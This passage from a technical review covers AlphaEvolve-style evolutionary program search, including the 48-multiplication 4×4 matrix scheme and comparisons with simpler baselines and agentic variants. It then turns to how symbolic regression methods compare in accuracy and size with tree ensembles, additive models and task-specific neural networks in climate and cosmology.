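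AlphaEvolve originally used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compared an expensive model with a much cheaper one on a fairly easy problem. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but it beat the best published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model failed to find the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than mixed runs, possibly because weaker models add variety. AlphaEvolve has been generally available on Google Cloud since July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Customers can set each model's share of the calls, and an example in Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* sends 90% of them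 to a Flash model.

FunSearch needed tests that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions, so it can use around 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. To avoid wasting that time, it tests each new program on small, easy cases first, and on harder ones only if the program does well enough.

The evaluator can also return several scores, such as speed and accuracy. Another language model can grade qualities that are hard to measure with code, such as simplicity. Novikov and colleagues found that using several scores often improved the result even when they cared about only one of them. They suggest this is because programs that do well on different scores also differ in structure, which gives the model a wider range of examples.

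The archive of past programs is designed to preserve that range. It combines islands with an idea from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs into the cells of a grid by their traits and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such traits. A short program can stay in the archive even if a long one scores higher, because the two occupy different cells. PySR's hall of fame works similarly, with complexity as the only trait.

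### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication. The school method for two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of real or complex numbers using 48 multiplications. A few methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they cannot be used to multiply larger matrices block by block.

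In a scheme of this type, each of the 48 products is a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix times a weighted sum of entries from the second. Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of the products. The scheme has 2,304 weights, many of them zero, and the difficulty is to find values that give the right answer for every pair of matrices.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for these weights by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, rather than writing the weights directly. It started from a standard optimiser. The evaluator ran each new version from many random starting points and recorded the smallest number of products for which that version found a working scheme, and how often it succeeded. The evaluator also rounded the weights to whole or half numbers, so a scheme counted only if it was exactly right. After 15 mutations, the program added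 random noise at several points, pushed the weights towards whole and half numbers, and penalised large values. Versions of this approach improved the record for 14 matrix sizes.

*Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, October 2026) still gives 48 as the best count for any number system in which one can divide by 2. The only lower count is 47, which an earlier DeepMind system found in 2022 and which works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The first scheme with 48 multiplications needed complex numbers, even for multiplying real matrices. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) transformed it into an equivalent scheme that uses only fractions.

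Small adjustments to the scheme are unlikely to lead to a better one. *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) proves that any other scheme with 48 products must differ from the known family in at least four products. A common search method alters two products at a time, so it cannot leave that family without changing the number of products.

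Going from 49 to 48 multiplications saves about 2%, but extra additions can cancel the saving. The first version without complex numbers needed 315 additions, subtractions and scalings. Dumas and colleagues have cut that to 204, but Strassen's method needs as few as 156 for 4×4 matrices.

For very large matrices, theorists use different methods and express the number of operations as a power of n, the number of rows. Repeated use of the 48-product scheme takes about n^2.79 operations, against n^2.81 for Strassen's. In October 2026, Shpilka (2026) explained an OpenAI result that lowers the power to 2.25 in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The following month, OpenAI released a preprint arguing that no method can go lower. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the machine-checked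 proof released with the preprint is only partial. None of this work affects the record for 4×4 matrices.

### Programs that solve, construct or search

The priority function builds the cap set, so a reader can see from its code which features of a vector lead to its inclusion. The matrix program is an optimiser that searches for a multiplication scheme, and its code does not contain the scheme. In other cases, the user wants the evolved program itself.

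| Role of the program | Example | What the evaluator scores | What the code shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | FunSearch's bin-packing rule | How well the rule performs on test cases | How it makes each decision |
| Constructs an object | FunSearch's priority function | The size of the cap set | How to build the set |
| Searches for an object | AlphaEvolve's optimiser | The best scheme it finds | How the search proceeds |

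Bin packing is the task of fitting items of various sizes into as few equal bins as possible, here with the items arriving one at a time. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch's rules do this only if the item fits very tightly. Otherwise they tend to choose a bin with more space, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill. On the largest of four standard test sets from OR-Library, a public collection of problems, FunSearch used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and best fit used 4.94% more. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes another program of this kind, a rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres.

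A search program can be easy to read even when its result is hard to understand. A programmer could understand every line of the matrix optimiser, including why it adds noise and favours half-integers, and still not know why 48 products are enough. Any explanation would lie in the scheme, which is also readable but is a long list of numbers. The 2025 version without complex numbers has 1,072 nonzero weights, and the sparsest version that Dumas and colleagues found has 624. Anyone can check by algebra that the scheme works without looking at the optimiser, and the mathematicians who removed the complex numbers did so by studying the scheme's symmetries.

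### Search mode and generalizer mode

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, give speed as the main reason for evolving search programs, even though such programs explain little. They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, many of which ask for the best arrangement of points, shapes or numbers. A call to a language model is slow and expensive, while scoring one arrangement often takes very little computation. If the model writes a program that constructs a single arrangement, each call yields only one arrangement to score, whereas a program that searches can test millions.

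In what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, each new program receives the best object found so far and a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it. Programs that make large, rough changes tend to do best early on, and programs that make fine adjustments do best later. The final object may therefore come from a series of different programs. A reader might have to go through all of them to see how the object was found, and the last one might be useless if started from scratch. Georgiev and colleagues write that programs from search mode are not easy to interpret, and they used the mode when they did not need interpretable code. The objects can still be studied, and one of them led to a paper by Tao.

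In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve searches for a program that constructs a good object for any size n, and scores each candidate over a range of sizes. A program that only memorised answers for small n would fail on larger ones, so a successful program has to capture a pattern. This is harder and worked on fewer problems, but the output is much closer to a mathematical statement. In one success, AlphaEvolve produced a general construction of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces with finitely many points. A second Google system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works and derived a formula for its size, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

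Novikov and colleagues suggest that the right choice between a program that constructs an object and one that searches for it depends on the object. A highly symmetric object usually has a short description, so a program that constructs it can be short too. An irregular object may have no description much shorter than a list of its parts, and then a search program may be the only practical option.

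### How much does the evolution matter?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have many components, and it is hard to tell from their successes which ones are necessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares this type of system with two much simpler methods. Random sampling repeatedly gives a language model the same prompt and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, asks for another batch, and repeats this a few times. Neither method favours high-scoring programs when building a prompt.

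AlphaEvolve is closed, so the main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open system of the same type. The test used nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Every method used the same brief prompt, models from the Gemini 2.5 family and a budget of $20 per problem. The table gives results for five of the nine problems. Higher is better except in the second row.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve (published) | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
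|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere, 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circles packed in a square, total radius | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

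Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve's published results on four. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. The simple methods finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. They were also competitive in the study's three other areas: machine learning competitions, heuristics for combinatorial problems, and the design of AI agents.

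The comparison with ShinkaEvolve uses only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because the runs were expensive, so luck could have decided some of the close results. The comparison is also weak evidence about AlphaEvolve, which had an unknown and probably much larger budget. On the sphere problem, where progress requires improving an already elaborate arrangement, none of the $20 methods came close to 593.

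Two further experiments suggest that the set-up matters. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circle problem contains expert advice, such as to consider placing circles at the corners and edges. It reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the uncertainty inequality so that the search covered a wider class of functions. Before this, AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the study had lowered the record only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. With the new formulation, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

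People design the formulation, so part of the credit for a discovery belongs to them. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but the scientists in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months adjusting the goals and constraints they gave to AlphaEvolve before it produced valid solutions. As in Hillar and Sommer's objection to the double pendulum result, a program's good ideas may come from outside the program, here from the prompt as well as the evaluator.

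### Open versions and agents that run experiments

Several groups have built open versions of AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve follows the original design closely, with islands, a MAP-Elites archive and prompts that contain earlier programs. ShinkaEvolve adds a filter that rejects candidates too similar to existing ones, and it learns during the run which language models to call. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced a third system, which beat both on six of nine problems with the same settings and budget, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine.

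All these systems normally produce each candidate with a single request to the model, which sees earlier programs and their scores but cannot run any code before it answers. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, October 2026), a language model agent manages each island for the whole search. The agent can edit a program, write its own test scripts, run them and study the output before it submits anything to the evaluator. It can run up to ten such experiments per submission. Submitted programs go into a MAP-Elites archive, and the agent regularly sees some of the best programs from neighbouring islands.

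To test whether the experiments help, Peng and colleagues built an otherwise identical version without them. They compared both versions with OpenEvolve on bin packing and on scheduling jobs in a simulated factory, using three inexpensive language models and five runs with each. The evaluator's test cases were hidden, so the agents had to invent their own. With every model, the agents that could experiment produced the best programs on average, both on the hidden cases and on new ones. They also reached the other methods' final quality with far fewer official evaluations, but whether this saved money depended on the model and the budget.

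This is better evidence for a particular component than a record on a famous problem would be, because everything else stayed the same. It also fits the results of Gideoni and colleagues. The experiments give the model new information about how its program behaves, whereas a more elaborate way of choosing parents only reuses information the search already has.

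## How much accuracy does an equation give up on ordinary prediction data?

Most prediction problems have no known law behind them. The task is to predict one column of a table about houses, cars or patients from the other columns. On such tables, the best symbolic regression programs have matched or beaten large ensembles of decision trees, but most symbolic regression programs have been less accurate than the ensembles. The main evidence is SRBench, a 2021 benchmark by La Cava and colleagues. Its choice of data has a serious weakness, and later studies have mostly compared equations with each other or with other interpretable models.

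### Equations against tree ensembles

La Cava and colleagues ran 14 symbolic regression methods and 7 standard machine-learning methods on 122 datasets. They call these "black-box" problems because the methods are given no information about the process behind the data, so the term here describes the data rather than the model. Only 46 of the datasets contain real observations, and the other 76 come from simulations or artificial functions. Each method trained on three quarters of the rows and predicted the rest. This was repeated ten times per dataset with different splits, and the results use the median R² of the ten runs. Each equation search was limited to 500,000 candidates or 48 hours. The comparison took 1.29 million core hours, or about 147 years on a single processor core.

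The strongest black-box models in the test were tree ensembles. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a house has more than three bedrooms, and predicts a fixed number at the end of each path. A random forest averages many trees, each trained on a different random sample. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular versions of gradient boosting. In this test an ensemble could contain 1,000 trees.

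Operon had the highest test R² of the 21 methods. Like PySR, it evolves equations and fits their constants with an optimiser. Three other equation programs, SBP-GP, FEAT and EPLEX, came next, followed by XGBoost in fifth place and LightGBM in sixth. GP-GOMEA, also an equation program, was seventh, random forests were ninth, and AI Feynman was last.

Operon's lead over every other method was statistically significant. SBP-GP significantly outperformed both XGBoost and LightGBM. FEAT, which evolves several short expressions and adds them together with fitted weights, significantly outperformed LightGBM, but La Cava and colleagues do not report a significant lead over XGBoost.

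The differences in size were much larger. Operon, FEAT, EPLEX and GP-GOMEA produced models 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the tree ensembles. SBP-GP was the exception among the leading equation programs because some of its settings let an expression grow to 5,000 nodes. FEAT was about as accurate as SBP-GP, with significantly smaller models. When La Cava and colleagues ranked all 21 methods on accuracy and size, the Pareto front consisted of three equation programs: Operon, GP-GOMEA and DSR, which trains a neural network to propose short equations.

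On this test, the best equations gave up no accuracy compared with boosted trees. But ten of the 14 symbolic methods finished below XGBoost, and two of them, AI Feynman and a Bayesian method called BSR, finished below ordinary linear regression. La Cava and colleagues suggest that few of these datasets have the symmetries and separable parts that AI Feynman relies on.

The tuning was reasonably fair to the tree ensembles. The grid had at most six combinations of settings for each symbolic method and 450 for XGBoost, but the XGBoost grid left out tree depth, one of the main settings people adjust. The benchmark's neural network ranked only 18th, but the tuning never varied its size, so this is weak evidence about neural networks in general.

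### One family of datasets

Fabrício Olivetti de França, one of the benchmark's authors, later criticised its choice of data. About half of the 122 datasets are Friedman datasets, a synthetic family generated from nonlinear functions with added noise. They differ mainly in the number of rows and inputs, the amount of noise and how the inputs interact. For example, fri_c0_250_5 has 250 rows and five inputs.

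An average over all 122 datasets therefore gives the Friedman datasets about as much weight as all the others combined. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that the leading equation programs differ noticeably in performance on the Friedman datasets but perform similarly on the rest. Operon comes first most often on the Friedman half, so the overall ranking may be biased in its favour. Equations may also fit smooth functions better than trees do, because trees predict in steps.

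La Cava and colleagues checked for this problem in an appendix. The rankings moved somewhat when they separated the Friedman datasets from the rest, but they saw only one large change. Kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a row's similarity to the training rows, did badly on the Friedman datasets and very well on the others. They also found a group of real-world datasets on which Operon was mediocre, while linear models and several programs with lower overall ranks, including DSR, did well.

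The criticism weakens Operon's claim to first place more than it weakens the case for equations in general. If the leading methods perform alike outside the Friedman family, a good equation still predicts about as well as the ensembles there. The statistical tests do call for more caution, because they treat each dataset as independent evidence, and 60 or so variants of one problem provide much less evidence than 60 unrelated problems.

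### The best of 30 runs

The second major edition of the benchmark reduced the share of Friedman datasets. In *Call for Action* (2025), Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues tested 25 symbolic regression methods, including PySR, on 12 of the original 122 datasets. They removed datasets as too easy if linear regression or every earlier method had an R² above 0.99. They then sorted the rest into 12 clusters by size and by how well the earlier methods had done, and took the most central dataset from each. They allowed at most a quarter of the selection to be Friedman datasets, and three of the 12 are.

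Each method ran 30 times per dataset, with up to six hours to tune its settings and one hour for the final search. No method won overall. Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD were among the highest scorers, and most of the leading methods fit their constants with an optimiser. Some methods that did poorly overall were the best on a particular dataset. For example, FFX, which came 13th in 2021, had the top score on one dataset, and Rils-Rols did almost as well there with a smaller expression.

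The headline chart makes every method look better than a user should expect, because it uses the highest test R² from 30 runs on each dataset. A user can also run a program 30 times, but can't tell which run will predict new data best without already having the true values for that data. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues call using the best run an optimistic view.

Taking the best run also favors inconsistent programs. Suppose one program has an average R² of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs, and another averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 30 runs will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean. The second program would then score about 0.80 and the first about 0.74, even though the second is usually worse.

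The chart also hides how badly some methods fail. Each curve shows the proportion of datasets on which a method's best R² reaches each threshold from 0 to 1, and the summary score is the area under that curve. This area equals the average of the best R² values, with negative values counted as zero. A method with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and −3 therefore gets 0.5, although its plain average is −0.5. Even so, some methods scored below 0.5, and on some datasets none of their 30 runs did better than predicting the mean.

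The 2025 edition of SRBench has no tree ensembles or standard neural networks, so it can't be used to measure how much accuracy an equation gives up compared with a black-box model. The SRBench website now advises researchers to choose their baselines from the 2025 results instead of the 2021 tables. That makes sense for comparing equation programs with each other, but only the 2021 tables include XGBoost.

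### PySR against other interpretable models

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of PySR on ordinary data. It compared PySR with eight other interpretable methods on 137 regression datasets: four kinds of linear or polynomial model, decision trees, nearest neighbours and two additive models. An additive model learns a separate curve for each input and adds up their values, so a person can see each input's effect on a graph. The best-known additive model is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns the curves by boosting and can include a few terms that combine two inputs.

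EBMs and PySR had the highest R² overall, with no statistically significant difference between them. PySR scored significantly higher than every method except EBMs. A second test, which used only each method's rank on each dataset, put EBMs alone at the top and PySR in the next group, with the other additive model and polynomial regression.

The two tests can disagree because ranks don't reflect the size of a win. Suppose an EBM beats PySR by 0.001 on eight datasets and loses by 0.1 on two. The EBM has the better average rank but the lower average R². EBMs probably win more often, but usually by small margins. A difference that isn't statistically significant could still be real.

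Billa and colleagues also tested the methods on target values outside the training range or in a gap within it, by sorting the values into four equal groups and holding out one group at a time. For instance, a model trained on the cheapest three quarters of houses would have to predict the prices of the most expensive quarter. PySR, which searches for equations, stayed at the top of the rankings with EBMs and the second additive model, while polynomial regression and decision trees dropped.

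These results don't show how much accuracy readable models give up, because the study includes no black-box model. If boosted trees had scored 0.05 higher than EBMs on these datasets, they would have beaten PySR by about the same amount. Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which found strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for additive models. But that comparison did not include symbolic regression, and Billa and colleagues note that it used a narrow set of datasets.

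The near-tie with EBMs also depends on the settings. To keep the models simple, Billa and colleagues limited each EBM to 200 rounds of boosting and two terms that combine inputs. An EBM with looser limits might have done better. They also limited PySR to five minutes for the final search, one processor core, and 12 inputs, which a preliminary step selected.

This study, too, probably still includes the Friedman datasets. Billa and colleagues describe their data as real-world and say they removed synthetic datasets from the 271 regression datasets in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, which SRBench also uses. La Cava and colleagues had added 130 datasets with known equations to that collection and classed another 76 as synthetic. Removing all 206 would leave 65, but Billa and colleagues kept 137, so dozens of synthetic datasets must have stayed in unless the collection has changed a great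 deal.

### Small and large tables

PySR did exceptionally well on the smallest third of the datasets, but did worse relative to the other methods as the number of rows grew. Its equations stayed small at every size. Billa and colleagues gave PySR 15 minutes instead of five on ten of the larger datasets, and its R² hardly changed. They suspect the problem is the rule that picks one equation from the Pareto front, which may favour short equations too strongly when there is enough data to support longer ones.

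PySR performed well on tables with many inputs, even though more inputs make the space of possible equations much larger. EBMs and several other methods got worse on these tables. Billa and colleagues attribute PySR's performance there to the preliminary selection of inputs. PySR also did well where the relationship was far from linear. When a single input was strongly correlated with the target, all the methods performed about the same, and a linear model may be all a user needs in such cases.

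Equations can overfit, which means they match quirks of the training data so closely that they predict new data poorly. In *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization*, de França (2025) describes this problem in his own program, TIR, which builds each equation as a ratio of two sums. On some small SRBench datasets, TIR reached a perfect R² of 1 in training but a negative R² on the test rows. Penalizing equation size on small datasets improved the results. De França later replaced the penalty with a search for a Pareto front, which needs less tuning. The gain on small datasets was slight and not statistically significant.

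A preference for short equations can help when a dataset has few rows and may hurt when it has many. Existing benchmarks mostly test methods on few rows. In the 2025 edition of SRBench, ten of the 12 datasets have 1,000 rows or fewer, and the largest has 31,104. The 2021 edition includes datasets with up to a million rows, but La Cava and colleagues trained every method on at most 10,000 of them to save computing time.

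That limit matters for the comparison with tree ensembles because a large ensemble can use extra rows to learn finer details, while an equation of 30 nodes has little room for them. The 2021 results show that equations can match boosted trees when both are trained on 10,000 rows, but not that they would still do so with a million. Billa and colleagues advise against symbolic regression for very large datasets because of the computation alone, since the search has to evaluate each candidate on all the rows.

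### New programs on the old datasets

*DIGEST* (October 2026), by Jin, Qiu and colleagues, presents the most recent program with results on all 122 SRBench datasets. The program uses one layer of a small language model to generate 500 starting equations, then improves them with an evolutionary search for 50 generations. It then trains the layer on the best equations found so far, and the layer generates the next 500. In these tests, an equation could have up to 60 symbols and 20 fitted constants.

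DIGEST had the highest median R² across the 122 datasets. The comparison included all 21 methods from 2021 (among them XGBoost, LightGBM and random forests) and two newer equation programs. DIGEST's equations were of moderate size, and it was on the Pareto front for accuracy and size.

Jin and colleagues give exact figures for a subset of 57 datasets with at most ten inputs. DIGEST had a median R² of 0.956 on this subset, and its equations averaged 53 nodes. TPSR, which uses a transformer to propose equations, had a median R² of 0.945 and averaged 96 nodes. By these medians, DIGEST left a fifth less of the variation unexplained than TPSR (4.4% against 5.5%), with equations little more than half as long. But 53 nodes is over ten times the size of Kepler's law and close to the limit of 60 symbols, and a higher limit might have produced longer equations.

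Brush, a recent program that was among the high scorers in the 2025 edition, also has results on the 122 datasets. It can place an if-then rule anywhere in an equation, for example to use one formula for patients over 70 and another for everyone else. In *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (2025), Aldeia, Romano and colleagues report that Brush ranked second in accuracy and that its equations were often smaller than Operon's. It was more accurate than FEAT and produced smaller equations.

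These results agree with the 2021 finding that good equations can predict about as accurately as tree ensembles, but they add less new evidence than they seem to. Both studies reused the 2021 benchmark's tree-ensemble scores instead of running new, better-tuned versions, and both used the same 122 datasets, including the Friedman half. Neither the 2021 benchmark nor DIGEST's comparison on these datasets included PySR, so neither shows how it ranks against tree ensembles.

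Neither edition of SRBench tested tabular foundation models, and neither did Billa and colleagues or Jin and colleagues. These models are neural networks trained in advance on a very large number of tables, and they can make predictions for a new table without further training. A tie with the XGBoost of 2021 may therefore understate how much accuracy an equation gives up against the best black-box models of 2026.

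### Yes-or-no predictions

There is much less evidence on classification, where the answer is a category instead of a number. SRBench's prediction datasets are all regression problems. Billa and colleagues also tested seven methods on 79 classification datasets, but did not include PySR. They found no stable ranking, apart from a slight advantage for EBMs and poor results for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method.

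The Brush study, by Aldeia, Romano and colleagues, is a small direct test. It compared how well several methods reproduced medical scores from the records of 10,000 emergency patients, with 77 inputs per patient. One target was mean arterial pressure, which is one third of the systolic blood pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic. Brush and FEAT both reached an R² of 1.00 with about 13 nodes. A decision tree reached only 0.81 with more than 11,000 nodes, and a random forest 0.84 with about 3.5 million, because trees have to approximate a sloping line with many small steps.

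The order changed when the task was to flag patients at high risk, who made up only about one in ten. The labels came from two hospital warning scores, CART and a simplified version of MEWS, which give points when a vital sign crosses a threshold. Aldeia, Romano and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a method finds most of the high-risk patients with few false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

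On CART, Brush and a decision tree both scored 0.99, but the tree averaged 38 nodes and Brush averaged 74. FEAT scored only 0.69. On MEWS, the tree scored 0.99 and Brush 0.95, with about the same number of nodes. Without its if-then rules, Brush's score fell to 0.78 on CART and 0.88 on MEWS.

These tasks suited the trees because the labels came from threshold rules, just as the blood-pressure formula suited the equations. None of the targets was an actual outcome, such as whether a patient later had a cardiac arrest. The study shows that the best readable form depends on the problem, but two artificial labels from one hospital are not enough to judge how well equations classify in general.

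The table gives the main results. Ranks and scores are comparable only between rows that share a test.

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRBench 2021, 122 datasets | Operon | 1st of 21 | 10 to 1,000 times smaller than tree ensembles |
| SRBench 2021, 122 datasets | FEAT | 3rd | 10 to 1,000 times smaller than tree ensembles |
| SRBench 2021, 122 datasets | XGBoost | 5th | Up to 1,000 trees |
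| SRBench 2021, 122 datasets | LightGBM | 6th | Up to 1,000 trees |
| SRBench 2021, 122 datasets | GP-GOMEA | 7th | 10 to 1,000 times smaller than tree ensembles |
| SRBench 2021, 122 datasets | Random forest | 9th | Up to 1,000 trees |
| SRBench 2021, 122 datasets | AI Feynman | 21st | Not on the Pareto front |
| Jin and colleagues, 57 of the 122 | DIGEST | Median R² 0.956 | 53 nodes on average |
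| Jin and colleagues, 57 of the 122 | TPSR | Median R² 0.945 | 96 nodes on average |
| Billa and colleagues, 137 datasets | EBM | Top group by rank | One curve per input, up to two combined terms |
| Billa and colleagues, 137 datasets | PySR | Second group by rank, R² not significantly different from EBM | Small equations, even on large tables |
| High-risk patients, simplified MEWS | Decision tree | 0.99 (precision-recall) | 64 nodes on average |
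| High-risk patients, simplified MEWS | Brush | 0.95 (precision-recall) | 62 nodes on average |

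## How do readable equations and programs compare with neural networks built for the same task?

The previous section compared general-purpose methods on datasets from many fields. For a single important task, scientists and engineers often design a neural network specifically for it, choose its inputs carefully and train it on as much data as they can get. Readable formulas and programs have had mixed results against such networks. Formulas have matched them in cosmology, and programs have done so in predicting the choices of people and animals. But the best formula for cloud cover had more than three times the squared error of the best network, and an attempt to turn a network with 20 inputs into a formula failed completely.

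### Cloud cover

Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes that are typically 50 to 100 km wide. Many clouds are much smaller, so the model needs a rule that uses averages over each box, such as humidity and temperature, to estimate how much of the box is cloudy. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) compared rules ranging from two constants to thousands of weights. They took data from a simulation with a 2.5 km grid, fine enough to represent storms directly, and averaged it over boxes about 80 km wide. The rules could draw on 24 inputs.

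PySR and GP-GOMEA produced about 600 equations for this task. Grundner and colleagues kept those they could interpret that had an R² above 0.9 and obeyed most of a list of physical rules. One rule was that more humid air should not have less cloud. The table compares their preferred equation with other types of model. Errors are mean squared errors, in squared percentage points of cloud cover.

| Model | Inputs or terms | Fitted numbers | Error | R² |
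|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 inputs | About 10 | 250 | 0.86 |
| Polynomial | 10 terms | About 10 | 191 | 0.89 |
| PySR equation | 5 inputs | 11 | 104 | 0.94 |
| Network | 5 inputs | About 1,000 | About 66 | 0.96 |
| Network | 10 inputs | About 9,000 | 35 | 0.98 |
| Network | 24 inputs | About 10,000 | 30.5 | 0.98 |

The equation is typically wrong by about 10 percentage points of cloud cover, and the best network by about 5.5. Roughly half of the gap in squared error comes from the network's extra inputs, because a network restricted to the equation's five inputs has a squared error of about 66. The other half remains when both models use the same inputs. A network with only four inputs was slightly more accurate than the equation.

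The equation is still far better than anything else of its size. It adds a term for humidity and temperature, a term for how quickly humidity changes with height, and a term for the water in the air:

−1 / (w/1.16 + i/0.31 + 1.06)

Here w is liquid water and i is ice, both in milligrams per kilogram of air. At average humidity and temperature the first term is 0.44, and the second is zero if humidity does not change with height. With 0.31 mg of ice and no liquid water, the third term is −0.49 and the total is below zero, which the rule treats as clear sky. With ten times as much ice, the third term is −0.09 and the cloud cover is 35%. The constants also show that a gram of ice has the same effect as almost four grams of liquid water.

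A short equation is also easier to repair. Grundner and colleagues used calculus to find where their equation broke the rule about humidity, which it did in about 1% of cases, and corrected it without losing accuracy. The 24-input network broke the same rule when relative humidity was above 95%, and they judged it would be difficult to repair in a similar way.

None of the models did well at first on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model, and every R² was below 0.15. After the models were refitted on a single column of air at a single moment, the equation had the lowest error, at 148 against about 200 for the best networks. It had only 11 constants to adjust, so a tiny sample was enough. With 32 moments instead of one, networks with five or six inputs had errors about 35 lower than the equation's. With the most data, the models ranked in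 the same order as on the original simulation.

### Formulas in cosmology

In an early comparison, *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a graph network to predict the density of matter around simulated dark matter halos, which are clumps of invisible matter. A graph network calculates a "message" for each pair of neighbouring objects. The researchers then used Eureqa to find formulas for the network's internal steps and combined these into one formula with seven constants.

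A formula fitted to a neural network was less accurate than the network on the training data, with an average error of 0.081 against 0.063. But it was more accurate in the densest regions, which the researchers had left out of the training data. There the formula's error was 0.089 and the network's was 0.142. This is one formula and one dataset, so it does not establish that formulas generally cope better with unfamiliar data.

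Later work replaced the network entirely. The matter power spectrum describes how unevenly matter is spread through the universe at each length scale. A standard program, CAMB, calculates the simplest version from a few numbers such as the density of matter, but an analysis of a sky survey may repeat the calculation many times. Cosmologists therefore approximate slow programs with faster ones called emulators, many of which are neural networks.

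In *A precise symbolic emulator of the linear matter power spectrum* (2023), Bartlett and colleagues built an emulator from a fitting formula that physicists had published in the 1990s. They used Operon to search only for the correction needed to match CAMB. The correction has fewer than 40 fitted constants. The corrected formula has a typical error of 0.2% and runs 36 times faster than BACCO, a neural-network emulator.

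That formula covers the linear spectrum, which applies where differences in density are small. On smaller scales, gravity has pulled matter into dense clumps, and the calculation is much harder. In *syren-halofit* (2024), Bartlett and colleagues again improved an existing formula, halofit. Halofit's typical error was about 3%, measured against the numerical emulator EuclidEmulator2. Refitting its constants brought the error below 2%, and adding a short correction found by symbolic regression brought it to 1%. On separate simulations, the new formula was about as accurate as EuclidEmulator2 and BACCO, and it was again much faster. But it may share some of EuclidEmulator2's errors, because the team fitted it to that emulator's output.

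The approach has since been extended to the effects of exploding stars and black holes, which push gas around and change the power spectrum in ways that depend on the details of the simulation. *syren-baryon* (2025) provides formulas for the ratio of the spectrum with these effects to the spectrum without them, with errors comparable to those of earlier numerical emulators. *Symbolic Emulators for Cosmology* (2025) tests formulas in a full analysis modelled on the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies. The conclusions about the universe were consistent with those from the standard numerical methods, so the formulas were accurate enough for that purpose.

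These conditions favour an equation. The training data comes from a program, so researchers can generate as much as they like, and for the linear spectrum it contains almost no noise. The function is smooth and has few inputs. Physicists had already found most of the formula, so the search only had to fit a small remainder.

### Predicting what people and animals choose

Psychologists study learning with bandit tasks, in which a person or animal repeatedly chooses between options and receives rewards that vary. A cognitive model predicts each choice from the earlier choices and rewards. Researchers usually write such models by hand, as a few equations for how the value of each option changes. Recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, have predicted choices better than these handwritten models on large datasets.

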